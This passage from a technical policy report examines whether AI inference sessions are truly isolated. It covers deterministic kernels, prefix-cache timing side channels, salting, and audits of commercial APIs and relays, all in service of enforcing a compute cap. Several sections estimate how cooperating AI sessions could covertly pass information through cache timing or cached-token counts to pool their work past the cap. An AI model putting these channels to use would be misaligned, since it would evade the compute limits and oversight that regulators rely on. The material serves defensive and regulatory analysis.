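LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, used this work to build a deterministic mode. In one of its tests, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs over 50 trials, while the deterministic mode produced one. In speed tests, the deterministic mode took 34% longer on average, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. At launch it did not support mixture-of-experts models, but the examples in SGLang's *deterministic inference* documentation now include one.

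Other tests have found larger slowdowns. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a loss of up to 52% of throughput (tokens produced per second) for Llama-3 models in SGLang's deterministic mode. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% on larger models with vLLM's batch-invariant kernels. A provider would need about a third more chips to serve the same users if the same work took 34% longer, and almost four times as many if it lost 74% of its throughput.

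### Checking afterwards, or padding the batch

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one customer needs them. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together in SGLang and measured a total of 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, total throughput fell to 415 tokens per second.

The LLM-42 system generates tokens normally and then checks them. Every few dozen tokens, it recalculates the latest part of a reply in a batch of fixed size, so the kernels always add numbers in the same order. If the two versions differ, the system keeps the text up to the first mismatch, uses the checked token there and continues. It also replaces the KV cache entries from the first pass, since small errors in them could change later tokens. With one request in 11 requiring determinism, it produced 911 tokens per second, within 3%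 of the normal speed.

An isolation exemption would need the check on every request, and the evidence on how fast that would be is mixed. Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads even when it checked every request, but they measured speed only on Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues tested LLM-42 with more requests at once and found it slower than batch-invariant kernels. On Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, LLM-42 discarded 45% of the tokens from the first pass, compared with 24% on a similarly sized model without experts. A likely reason is that a rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, which changes the calculation much more than a change in the last few digits of a sum.

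CORUN, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, prevents the differences from arising. Most standard kernels give different results for different batch sizes, but the same result for any position in a batch of a given size. CORUN therefore processes each prompt alone and then generates replies in batches of exactly 256 slots, filling empty slots with dummy tokens. Zhao and colleagues state the guarantee as a determinism contract. Let Y be the reply to prompt x with random seed s, C the other requests, p the position in the batch and a the order of arrival. Then

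Y(x, s; C, p, a) = Y(x, s; C′, p′, a′)

for any other requests, position and order of arrival, provided the model, hardware and software stay the same. This is noninterference applied only to the words of the reply.

On three large mixture-of-experts models, CORUN's throughput was 15–324% higher than that of batch-invariant kernels, though usually lower than in normal mode. Its dummy tokens waste computing power when there are few users, so the design suits large offline jobs better than a chatbot with quiet hours.

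Zhao and colleagues tested the contract only on short outputs. They ran 32 prompts on each model, first alone and then in a batch of 32, and generated at most 8 tokens per prompt. The Feynman answers did not diverge until the 103rd token, so matching words over 8 tokens are weak evidence that the contract holds. The token probabilities also matched exactly, which is stronger evidence, because a small numerical difference would show up in the probabilities long before it changed a word.

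### Proving that replies are independent

Qin and colleagues wanted a guarantee covering everything a server does to a request, including batching, splitting prompts and reusing cached text. They call a system deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and the same initial random state always receive identical scores and tokens at every position that both replies reach. This must hold for any mix of other requests, but other users' outputs are not part of the comparison.

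The experiments compared the complete sets of next-token scores, bit by bit, under four kinds of change. The table shows how many pairs matched in some of the setups tested. All of these setups use the same attention kernel except Vosti, which uses its own.

| Software and model | Different batch | Prompt cut differently | Text read as a prompt or generated | Cached text reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
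| vLLM normal, Llama3.1-8B | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, Llama3.1-8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, Gemma3-4B | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| SGLang deterministic, Gemma3-4B | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| Vosti, either model | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

Qin and colleagues note that the mismatches are not necessarily bugs, since the developers may never have intended such a broad guarantee. A regulator still couldn't accept "deterministic mode" as evidence without testing the particular model and settings, because vLLM's mode passed every test on Llama but failed in all four categories on Gemma.

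Vosti, the paper's own system, comes with a computer-checked proof. The main theorem is that the scores at each step depend only on the fixed model and setup and on the request's own prompt and the tokens generated for it so far. The proof shows by induction that every entry in the KV cache equals the value a fresh calculation would give, and that no server step can break this rule. A second program checks the kernels by comparing a request in a batch with the same request alone and proving that both go through the same operations in the same order.

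In tests on seven models, all 5,488 comparisons matched. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but it was slower than the normal modes and SGLang's deterministic mode. The proof is about 65,000 lines long, for 14,000 lines of server code, and a computer can recheck it in under two minutes.

The proof relies on unverified parts, including the compiler that turns the kernels into machine code, the GPU itself and the connection between the two halves of the proof. Vosti also runs on only one GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models. The largest model tested has 31 billion weights, while many commercial services spread much larger models over many chips. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) suggests a way to handle experts. Integer addition gives the same total in any order, so the router's choices are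 the same on every machine. The paper demonstrates this on models of up to 30 billion weights.

### Timing stays open

All of these methods protect the content of a reply but not its timing, and Qin and colleagues explicitly exclude timing from their guarantee. Some of the methods create new delays. LLM-42 holds tokens back until it has checked them, so the customer waits longer when a rounding difference forces it to redo some work. Its checks also briefly pause every other request. CORUN processes prompts one at a time, so a long prompt delays everyone behind it.

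Requiring batch invariance would therefore do little to stop deliberate evasion, because cooperating sessions could communicate through timing instead of rounding. It also seems too burdensome to impose on every session if the only aim is to prevent slight changes in the wording of unrelated users' answers. A stronger argument for the requirement is that an inspector could re-run a recorded request and expect exactly the same reply.

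## Experiments on shared caches: what leaks between customers and what separation costs

Batch-invariant kernels keep one customer's request from changing the text of another's reply, but customers may also share a cache of text that the model has already processed. Sharing a cache mainly affects how fast replies arrive. Researchers have measured how much can be learned from that speed, and we can use their figures to estimate roughly how much two sessions could accomplish together through a cache.

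### How prefix caching works

Many prompts begin with text the model has already processed. A company's chatbot may put the same 2,000 tokens of instructions before every question, and each new turn of a conversation begins with all the earlier turns. With prefix caching, the server keeps the KV cache from earlier requests so that the model doesn't have to process that text again.

vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a design document for that program, describes a common method. The server divides text into blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and labels each full block with a hash, a short code computed from the contents that is practically unique. If H is the hash function and t_j the tokens in block j, the labels form a chain:

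h_0 = H(t_0), and h_j = H(h_{j−1}, t_j) for each later block.

Each label therefore depends on all the text up to that point, and so do the stored keys and values. For example, the word "bank" has different keys and values after "river" than after "savings".

When a request arrives, the server computes its labels from the beginning and reuses stored blocks until it reaches one it doesn't have. For example, if blocks hold four tokens and the first ten tokens of a 14-token prompt match an earlier request, the server reuses two blocks, or eight tokens. The third block matches only halfway, so the server processes the other six tokens from scratch. When memory runs short, it drops the blocks that have gone unused the longest.

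A server can reuse cached blocks only up to the point where two prompts first differ. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) gives the example of a shared opening of 2,119 tokens. If the prompts first differ at token 1,990, the server can reuse 124 blocks, but if they differ at token 5, it can reuse none.

With salting, the server includes a salt when it computes the first label, h_0 = H(salt, t_0), which changes every later label as well. Requests with different salts can't match, even if their text is identical. The extra calculation takes about 1.3 microseconds per request.

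### The same answer, sooner

A cache hit lets the model skip prefill for the matching text. Addagada tested this on an Nvidia A100 chip running a model with 7 billion weights. The first token of a reply took 149.6 milliseconds when the prompt's 2,119-token opening was new, and 32.8 milliseconds when it was cached.

A cache hit need not change the answer, because the stored values are the same as those from a fresh calculation, apart from rounding. Qin and colleagues found that the rounding often differs in vLLM's normal mode.

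However, the speed depends on what other people have sent. If a customer submits a document for the first time and the reply starts unusually fast, someone else on the same cache probably sent that document recently. The customer has to supply the text, so they can only confirm a guess this way. Guessing 16 unknown tokens of free text is hopeless, with about 10^83 possibilities by Addagada's count. An eight-digit account number in a standard form has only 10^8 possibilities, and checking whether one particular number is in the cache takes a single request.

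*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM introduced salts after researchers registered this leak as a security vulnerability. It also reports that the leak is harder to detect on a busy server, because queueing delays hide the time saved by a cache hit.

### Saved time passes down the queue

One possible fix is to delay the reply to a request that hits the cache until it would have gone out without the hit. Sun and Xiao tested an ideal version of this and found that it does not stop the leak, because other requests also benefit from the saved time.

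Serving software processes requests in steps. Each step takes requests in order of arrival until it reaches a limit, such as 2,048 tokens, and the next step starts as soon as it ends. If a cache hit lets one request skip 1,024 tokens, everything behind it moves up by 1,024 tokens. In a test on an otherwise idle Nvidia L40S chip, all 16 requests queued behind such a hit finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier, so skipping 68 milliseconds of work cut their combined waiting time by more than a second. Because the software works in whole steps, even a 16-token hit could bring most of the requests behind it forward by about 160 milliseconds.

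Sun and Xiao then applied their two-world test, in which another customer either has or has not sent a given text. An observer with a few ordinary accounts tries once to tell which is true. The observer's advantage is the chance of answering "cached" when the text is cached, minus the chance of answering "cached" when it isn't. Guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1.

To simulate other customers, Sun and Xiao replayed a public record of conversation traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud on a server running Llama-3.1-8B. At up to half of the server's capacity, the timing of the observer's other requests gave an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. For the 1,024-token text under load, the response time of the matching request itself gave an advantage of no more than 0.19. An early version of the experiment had lower scores on the shortest texts, from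 0.50 to 0.94. Sun and Xiao corrected the design and then repeated the corrected version with all settings fixed in advance, which makes the result more convincing.

Detection was less reliable in some other setups. At three quarters of capacity, the advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, mainly because the server had often already dropped the text. With four servers taking requests in turn, a single attempt had an advantage of at most 0.11 on a 1,024-token text, because it usually reached the wrong server. For a 70-billion-parameter model at half capacity, the advantage was about 0.45. Sun and Xiao did not test any commercial service.

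Even a very accurate test can mislead when few candidate texts are cached. By one estimate, a positive result is right at least 62% of the time if one candidate text in 100 is cached, but that minimum falls to 14% if one in 1,000 is.

### Why a visible benefit is also a leak

Sun and Xiao also proved a limit that applies to any defense. Suppose nobody can detect a single customer's use of a text with an advantage greater than ε. If k other customers have sent or stored that text, the benefit that one more customer gets from their copies is at most

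R × k × ε,

where R is the range of whatever the benefit is measured in. If the benefit is average response time, replies time out after one second, ten others have the text and ε is 0.001, then sharing can save the customer at most 10 milliseconds on average. If ε is zero, it saves nothing.

The proof replaces the text in the other customers' requests with random text of the same length, one customer at a time. Each replacement is a two-world test, so it can change what the last customer sees by at most ε. After k replacements, no other customer has the text, and the total change is at most k × ε. Faster replies are part of what the last customer sees, so the benefit can change by at most k × ε times its range.

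The theorem applies to customers within the provider's rate limits. It assumes that the time a step takes doesn't depend on the content of requests, which excludes mixture-of-experts models. The bound weakens when thousands of customers use the same text, so it doesn't rule out that very popular texts could provide a large benefit while leaking little about any one customer.

A provider could in principle keep a shared cache without leaking anything by simulating the schedule without hits between customers and releasing every reply at the simulated time. Customers would gain no speed, but the provider would save some energy. The provider would have to add small pauses, because it can't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken. Sun and Xiao estimate that, on a server kept busy with prefill, these pauses could use up the saving from one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds.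 Random delays would be worse for customers, because cutting the advantage to 0.1 took average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply.

They therefore recommend a separate salt for each trust domain, meaning a group of users or sessions that may safely learn about each other's text. An account is often too large a unit, because a relay may serve many unrelated people through one account, and audits have found relays that do this. The provider can't tell those people apart, so the relay would have to pass on a separate key for each of them.

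### What salting costs

The vLLM document describes salting as protection "without compromising performance". That is true of the hash calculation, but customers with different salts can no longer reuse each other's cached computation.

Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* that giving each user a separate cache increased the time to the first token by 2.3–8.9% on Llama-2-13B and 8.3–38.9% on Llama-2-70B. In tests of long conversations on larger models, the increase was about 50% for Qwen3-235B and 118% for DeepSeek-R1.

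How much cache reuse is lost by separating customers depends on whether text repeats within one user's requests or between users. In one set of chat conversations, Chu and colleagues found that 31% of text was reusable within a user's requests and 9% between users. In a collection of task prompts, 63% was reusable between users and none within a user's requests. Salting by customer would have little effect on the first workload but would eliminate all reuse in the second.

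Salting every session separately would take more compute, because the model would have to process the provider's instructions again for each new conversation. With 8,192 tokens of instructions and a model with 70 billion weights, that takes about 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP per conversation. In the invented service described earlier, where a reply takes 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP, this would add a little under half the compute of one reply to each conversation.

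Much of this loss seems avoidable. If the provider always keeps its own instructions in the cache, a hit on them reveals nothing about other customers, because it would happen whatever they sent. Addagada proposes applying a salt only from the point where prompts begin to differ, which would suit this arrangement. For a prompt with 2,000 shared and 119 private tokens, this would keep an estimated 93% of the benefit of full sharing. That figure is an extrapolation, and current serving software has no setting for such a salt.

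### Systems that share part of the cache

Several research systems try to keep more of the benefit by deciding which text is safe to share.

SafeKV, built by Chu and colleagues, treats every cache block as private at first. Pattern-matching rules look for text such as phone numbers, a small language model checks what the rules miss, and the main model handles uncertain cases. Blocks that pass are shared with everyone, and a monitor makes them private again if someone seems to be probing them. In the developers' tests, SafeKV stopped more than 94% of attempts to detect sensitive text, but those attempts relied on the response time of the matching request. Pennas and colleagues rebuilt SafeKV and found that it missed indirect clues such as "I work in the only bakery in the city".

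Pennas and colleagues built CacheSolidarity, which records which customer created each cached block and ignores the meaning of the text. When another customer first reuses a block, the system allows it and flags the block. Later customers can't reuse the original owner's text beyond the flagged block. They prove a form of noninterference with two exceptions: a hit on the first block of a prompt, and a correct guess on the first attempt.

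Sun and Xiao tested CacheSolidarity and detected the first reuse with an advantage of about 0.98. They could also detect the flags, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98, because a flag's position depends on what another customer sent. The proof doesn't cover this because it compares only caches with the same owners and flags. CacheSolidarity also turns protection off when hits and misses are hard to tell apart by response time. That looks unsafe, because Sun and Xiao's method worked during busy periods, when the older one didn't. Pennas and colleagues acknowledge that for customers who need absolute security, "full cache isolation is the only reliable approach".

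*CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes words marked as sensitive and shares the remaining passages, even if they appear at different places in two prompts. The paper's tests recovered none of the marked words directly, but guessing from the surrounding text recovered 2.2% exactly and 6.4% in meaning. A strict mode shares only fixed instructions and retrieved documents, but the choice of document can reveal the question. In a separate test of document retrieval by Sun and Xiao, an observer who knew when the question was asked could identify, in 85–97% of cases, which of four passages the victim had retrieved first.

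KVGov, Addagada's system, combines salts with other measures, including adding about 20 milliseconds of random noise to response times. In Addagada's simulation, the noise almost completely stopped one known attack. Sun and Xiao added the same noise to their recordings from a real server and still got an advantage of at least 0.987 at up to half capacity.

The last column of the table gives Sun and Xiao's results and assessments.

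| System | What customers still share | Reported performance | What remains detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeKV | Text judged harmless | 1.36–2.66 times the throughput of separate caches | Any text judged harmless (not tested) |
| CacheSolidarity | Text up to the first flag | Up to 70% more reuse than separate caches | First reuse and flags (advantage 0.97–0.98) |
| CachePrune | Passages without marked words | First token up to 4.5 times sooner than with no sharing between requests | Shared documents (not tested) |
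| KVGov with noise only | Everything | Not measured on a real server | Almost everything (advantage at least 0.987) |
| KVGov with a later salt | The common opening | Estimated 93% of the benefit kept | Use of the opening (not tested) |

CachePrune measures its speed gain against a baseline in which customers couldn't reuse even their own earlier text. Ordinary salting allows that reuse, so the gain over it would be smaller.

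CachePrune also poses a problem for a compute rule that the others don't, because one customer's earlier text can affect the content of another's answer as well as its timing. The stored values for a passage depend on the text that came before it in the original request, and the system recalculates only about a quarter of them for the new request and reuses the rest. The effect on quality is small, with scores of 0.28 instead of 0.30 on one set of questions. Even so, an exemption should allow reuse only when everything before the passage is identical.

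### How much joint work a cache could carry

One leaked bit can seriously breach privacy if it confirms that a rival company is studying a particular merger. For an inference cap, the rate at which bits pass between sessions matters more, because the concern is whether sessions can combine their work.

Each of Sun and Xiao's readings has two possible outcomes, so it yields at most one bit. Under load, a reading took 20 requests for a 4,096-token text and 176 for a 256-token text, with a total input of around 20,000 tokens in each case. Their server processed 2,048 tokens in about 156 milliseconds, so a reading would occupy it for about 1.5 seconds. The channel would carry only about 0.7 bits per second even if the server did nothing else.

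A pair of sessions would have to process 16 million tokens per second to pass one session's full output, up to 800 bits per second, through the cache. On a model with 70 billion weights, this takes about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than double the rate at which Aguirre's reporting requirement would begin. Two sessions therefore could not practically follow each other's reasoning through the cache.

Adding servers would not help much. If each of the 5,000 model copies in the hypothetical service ran as fast as the test server and did nothing but take readings, together they would carry about 3,300 bits per second, equal to the uncompressed output of about four sessions.

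Passing on a finished result is much easier. A ten-bit answer would take ten readings, or about 15 seconds. On the 70-billion-weight model, those readings would use 2.8 × 10^16 FLOP, less than 1% of the 10^19 FLOP in the earlier example of a long calculation with a short answer.

A cache hit also links the two sessions in Aguirre's compute causal graph, because the second session uses numbers calculated for the first. The linked work is only what the second session would otherwise have done itself, which is 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP for 2,000 tokens on the same model. A regulator could count that skipped work as if the second session had done it, without adding the two sessions' compute together.

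### What the estimate leaves out

Sun and Xiao designed their method for an observer whose target doesn't cooperate. Two cooperating sessions could agree on texts and timing in advance and use the server when it is quiet. On an idle server, a reading took only four requests and about 8,000 tokens, which would allow roughly 1.6 bits per second, slightly above the Orange Book's acceptable rate for most settings.

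Billing information could carry far more data than timing. If an API reports how many tokens came from the cache, the customer doesn't need to measure time. A 4,096-token text has 256 blocks, so the number of matching blocks could convey about eight bits per request. At 3,000 requests per minute, this would be 400 bits per second, or half of one session's uncompressed output. No experiment has tested this theoretical maximum, but it shows why an estimate based only on timing may be much too low.

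Salting would close both routes between customers. In vLLM, the salt arrives with the request, which suits privacy but not a cap, because two cooperating accounts could send the same salt. KVGov instead calculates each customer's salt from the customer's identity and a secret that the server keeps. A cap would need KVGov's design, with any key the customer supplies used only to divide the cache further. Sessions belonging to one customer could still share a cache, but that customer's own program can already copy text between them.

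Salts do not stop cooperating sessions from signaling through the queue by sending more or less work. They also don't protect caches that store finished answers and return them when a new question is similar enough to an old one, as some services do. Addagada points out that these caches need a separate index for each customer, because a salt doesn't make two questions less similar. Such a cache matters more for a compute rule than a KV cache does, because it can give one session the complete result of another's work in a single request. An exemption should therefore not allow customers to share one.

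## Audits of commercial services: where separation held and where it failed

Most of the cache experiments described so far ran on the researchers' own servers. Other researchers have tested live commercial services by opening two accounts, sending a text from one, and checking whether they could detect it from the other. This test doesn't need the provider's help, so a regulator could run it too.

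### Timing tests in 2024

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. They tried to produce a cache hit by sending a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account and then a prompt with the same first 95% from a second account. They ensured a miss by sending new random letters. They measured the time to the first token of the reply 250 times for each case, in random order.

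If the two accounts don't share a cache, both sets of times come from the same distribution. Gu and colleagues compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = the maximum over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)],

where F(t) is the share of replies that started within time t. They reported caching only if a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. With up to four levels of testing on each of 22 models, the chance of even one false alarm in the whole study was below one in a million.

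Gu and colleagues first tested each provider with a single account. Where they found caching, they tested two accounts in one organization (a customer's billing account, which can have many users), then two unrelated accounts. They detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. At seven of them, unrelated customers shared a cache: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the tests found this sharing only in a model that converts text into numbers for uses such as search, not in their chat models. Users of two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, shared caches only within their own organization, as the companies' documentation said.

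These results are now mainly of historical interest. In October 2024, Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations. A year later, *CacheProbe* (Fahey 2026) tested direct connections to OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks and found no cache sharing between unrelated accounts.

### What providers document now

Providers now publish rules about who can share a cache. The table combines current documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic (*Prompt caching*) and Google Cloud (*Prompt caching*). A workspace or project is a subdivision of an organization.

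| Service | Who can share a cache |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | One organization, within one processing region |
| Claude through Anthropic's API, Claude Platform on AWS or Microsoft Foundry | One workspace |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | One organization |
| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Google | One organization (Anthropic) or one project (Google Cloud) |

The two companies give conflicting descriptions of the Google service. An organization can run many projects, so a regulator would have to find out which description is right before accepting either as a guarantee.

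All of these boundaries separate one provider account holder from another, so they protect one company's text from other companies. But an account holder may be a business whose app has a million users, and those users can all share one cache unless the business separates them itself.

### How a relay merges its customers

Relays make this problem much larger. Suppose Alice and Bob are strangers who each have an account with a model provider. The provider sees two organizations and keeps their caches apart.

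Now suppose they both use OpenRouter, a relay that offers many companies' models through one account. Alice sends a long confidential document with her OpenRouter key. OpenRouter checks her key and forwards the document to the provider using its own key, so the provider caches it under OpenRouter's account. When Bob sends the same document through OpenRouter, the provider finds it in that cache. The reply he gets includes the number of tokens reused, so he knows that another customer recently sent the document.

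Fahey tested this in November and December 2025, with 250 pairs of samples for each setup. The table shows what one account could detect about another.

| Provider | Direct connection | OpenRouter's shared key | OpenRouter with customers' own provider keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Hit rate of 100% | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Faster replies (p = 4 × 10^−15) | No sharing detected |
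| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Hit rate of 4.8% | No sharing detected |

The OpenAI result is weak by Fahey's own rule, which counted reported cache hits as positive only if they occurred in more than half of the requests. Still, two random texts of this length would almost never match by chance, so even a few hits suggest some sharing. The low hit rate may be due to routing, since OpenAI keeps cached text on individual machines and a request can reuse it only if it reaches the same machine.

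Fahey contacted OpenRouter in November 2025 and sent a draft of the paper in December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not respond after Fahey gave it access.

### A test with four requests

Switching from OpenRouter's key to a customer's own key can also change the routing and the available capacity, so Fahey's comparison doesn't isolate the cause. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that changes one thing at a time and uses the provider's count of cached tokens, which is more reliable than timing. The table shows the two main outcomes, with the counts from the paper's OpenAI tests.

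| Request | Cached tokens if the customers share a cache | Cached tokens if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Alice sends a new random text | 0 | 0 |
| Bob sends the same text | 1,408 | 0 |
| Alice sends it again | 1,408 | 1,408 |
| Bob sends a different random text | 0 | 0 |

Alice's second request checks that caching is working. If it also returns zero, the test is inconclusive. Bob's last request checks that the service doesn't report cached tokens for every text.

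Sun and colleagues installed five open-source relay programs and set up each with two customers, Alice and Bob, who shared a single provider key. Bob could detect Alice's text in all five, with both OpenAI and Anthropic as the provider. None of the programs assigns customers to separate provider keys by default. Three choose a new key for each request, so an operator who buys more keys spreads each customer's text across more caches. When the researchers gave Alice and Bob separate provider accounts in two of the programs, Bob could no longer detect Alice's text but Alice could still reuse her own, which shows that the shared account caused the leak.

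Separation can also vary within one program. In Sub2API, one of the five, the general route for OpenAI-style requests leaked, but the route for Grok, xAI's family of models, kept customers apart. Some relays forward requests to other relays, and in one test the second relay undid the first one's separation by replacing the customer's identity. To certify a relay, a regulator would therefore have to check every route to a provider, not just the relay's name or software.

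### Reads between accounts on OpenRouter

Sun and colleagues then tested popular models on OpenRouter. Before they knew any results, they listed the 28 proprietary chat models that appeared in its daily top 50 between July 26 and August 1, 2026. For 12 of them, on at least one route, one account could detect text sent by another. One model showed no leak on the route tested, 11 gave inconclusive results and four went untested.

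The 12 models accounted for 33.7% of the 28 models' token volume and 7.1% of all OpenRouter traffic. These percentages measure how popular the models are, not how many requests were exposed. OpenRouter may use several routes for one model, and the tests used only one pair of accounts.

On another relay, the researchers recovered a sequence of eight words sent by their second account, where each word was one of four known options. This took 258 requests, including controls, and about 54 seconds, or 0.3 bits per second. Two cooperating sessions could transfer information faster. On one route, the count of cached tokens rose by exactly one when the matching text grew by one word, so a sender could signal a number by choosing how much of an agreed text to cache. This makes the earlier estimate of about eight bits per request more plausible, although only one of 11 Grok models on that relay consistently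 gave such precise counts.

### What it would cost to keep relay customers apart

Sun and colleagues propose that a relay calculate a code for each customer from their identity and a secret key, much as KVGov calculates its salts. The provider would have to use this code whenever it reads from or writes to the cache. They tested this on one relay program connected to OpenAI. One customer could detect another's text in all three trials without the code and in none of the three with it, and customers could still reuse their own text.

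The cost depends on where in the prompt the code starts to apply. Coding agents such as Claude Code begin every request with long public instructions that many customers share. If the code separated customers starting at the first token, the modeled cost would rise to 2.29–3.14 times that of full sharing. If it applied only after the public instructions, the cost would rise by 1.7–2.5%. This second option resembles Addagada's idea of a salt that starts where prompts begin to differ.

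The estimate comes from replaying 5,713 requests at typical cache prices. The requests were built from real chatbot conversations and public agent instructions. The estimate leaves out the cost of refusing requests when the relay can't guarantee separation, and it assumes the operator has correctly marked which text is public.

In August 2026, none of the providers that Sun and colleagues tested offered such a code as an enforced boundary. OpenAI now tells businesses that giving each customer a separate cache key will "help prevent cache-hit probing". This is useful, but it is not a guarantee, and the relay chooses the keys.

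A relay could instead give each customer a separate workspace at Anthropic. Sun and colleagues reported a limit of 100 workspaces per organization, and Anthropic's *Workspaces* now lists a default limit of 1,000, with more available on request. OpenRouter reports 10 million users, so 1,000 workspaces would still average 10,000 users each.

### Faults that exposed other people's chats

Ordinary software faults can reveal far more than a cache does. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. Some may also have seen the first message of another user's new conversation. OpenAI traced the problem to an open-source library that fetched user data over shared connections. If a request was canceled at the wrong moment, its data could stay in the connection and go to the next user. A change to OpenAI's servers had sharply increased cancellations.

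The fault was in the software around the model, so neither batch-invariant kernels nor salts would have prevented it, and an inspection limited to the model server would have missed it. However, users couldn't choose whose data they received, so cooperating sessions could hardly have used the fault to work together.

A flaw that OpenAI fixed in October 2026 gave an attacker much more control. The attacker could put harmful code in a public ChatGPT conversation and send someone the link, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that draws on an analysis by the security team Parameter Labs. If the person opened the link while logged in, the code could copy their private chats to another server and use ChatGPT's internal tools in their name. The researchers, who had tested the flaw only on their own accounts, reported it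 on October 18. OpenAI rated it critical, fixed it by October 26 and paid them $5,000. A month earlier, Ofonagoro's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session* (2026) had reported another such flaw.

Two willing customers don't need a flaw like this, because they can copy text to each other. The flaw matters for a cap because an attacker who took over many accounts could use their owners' sessions in one project, and the provider would see unrelated customers. An exemption could require providers to report such flaws and fix them quickly. Withdrawing the exemption after a single flaw would be too harsh, since any large service will have some, and would give providers a reason to hide them.

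### What a test from outside can and cannot show

A positive result in a well-controlled test is strong evidence that information passed between two accounts on one route at one time. A negative result is much weaker evidence of separation, because the request may have reached a different server or the cached text may have expired.

Some of the audits missed caching that was known to exist. In 2024, DeepSeek's API reported cache hits to Gu and colleagues, but they found no difference in timing. When Fahey connected directly to Groq, replies that should have used the cache were slower on average than the others. The four-request test can also make a shared cache look separate. If Alice's first request fails to create a cache entry but Bob's succeeds, Alice's repeat may hit Bob's entry.

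Leaks can also be intermittent. On one commercial relay, Sun and colleagues found a leak in only one of eight valid tests. If each test has a one-in-eight chance of detecting a leak, ten tests will all miss it 26% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it requires 23. Auditors would need about 3,000 consecutive negative results to show with 95% confidence that a test would detect a leak less than once in 1,000 attempts, and that finding would apply only to the route tested during the test period.

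Noninterference has to hold for every possible history, but an outside test samples only a few. The test also covers only the channels the tester thought of, so a cache test can't detect leaks through shared files or a memory feature. A dishonest provider might also recognize test prompts made of random letters and handle them differently.

Outside tests are still worth running because they are cheap and can be done without warning the provider. The larger tests by Gu and colleagues cost between $1.69 and $8.44 each. A regulator could treat a confirmed leak as grounds for an investigation, but evidence that sessions are isolated would have to come from inspections with the provider's cooperation.

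### Why an exemption has to cover relays

If an exemption applied only to model providers, they would have to decide how to count a relay's traffic without knowing who sent it. They could treat everything under the relay's key as one customer's work, but that would combine the sessions of unrelated users. OpenRouter reports more than 200 trillion tokens a month, or about 77 million per second. Processing these tokens with a 70-billion-weight model would take roughly 10^19 FLOP/s, a tenth of Aguirre's cap. OpenRouter splits this work among many providers, but a larger relay that relied on one provider could reach the cap even if none of its users were working together.

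Alternatively, the provider could count each of the relay's sessions separately. One customer could then run 400,000 cooperating sessions through the relay, enough to reach the cap in the hypothetical service described earlier, and the provider could not tell that they all belonged to the same customer.

A relay would therefore have to keep its customers separate all the way to the provider and let the provider see which sessions belong to the same customer. A code like the one Sun and colleagues propose could do both without revealing the customer's name. But their code also depends on the model and the provider, so a customer would have different codes at different providers. This helps privacy, but a regulator who wanted to add up a customer's sessions across providers would need the relay's records.

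The simplest rule would be to count a relay's traffic as one customer's unless the relay accepts these duties and inspection. A small relay could ignore the duties, because its traffic is far below the cap even when counted as one customer's. The default would also cover operators unlikely to cooperate, such as those who resell access to consumer subscriptions. Sub2API is built for sharing subscriptions in this way, and its documentation warns that using it may break providers' terms.

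## Services built to keep no data: the guarantees providers already give

Outside tests can catch a leak but can't show that sessions are isolated, so a provider seeking an exemption would have to offer better evidence. Several large companies already make guarantees about how their AI services handle requests. They designed these guarantees to protect users' privacy, and only some of the guarantees would help enforce a limit on computing.

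### Four kinds of guarantee

The guarantees differ mainly in how much the customer has to take on trust. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Guarantee | What the provider commits to | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Contractual promise, such as zero data retention | Not keeping prompts and replies after answering | Staff or software keep them anyway, and nobody outside can tell |
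| Documented configuration | Running the service with stated settings, such as separate caches | The document is wrong, or an update changes the setting |
| Independent audit | Letting outside experts examine the system | The experts miss something, or the system changes after they leave |
| Attested software on protected hardware | Running only listed software, which can be checked before anyone sends data | The software has a flaw, or someone defeats the hardware |

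Apple's 2024 description of its private AI service, *Private Cloud Compute*, explains why a bare promise to keep no data is hard to check and even hard to honor. A new version of a service may accidentally log more than the old one, or an engineer looking into a fault may record thousands of requests. A provider that runs its own machines can read every prompt on them, according to *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for private AI services on widely available hardware.

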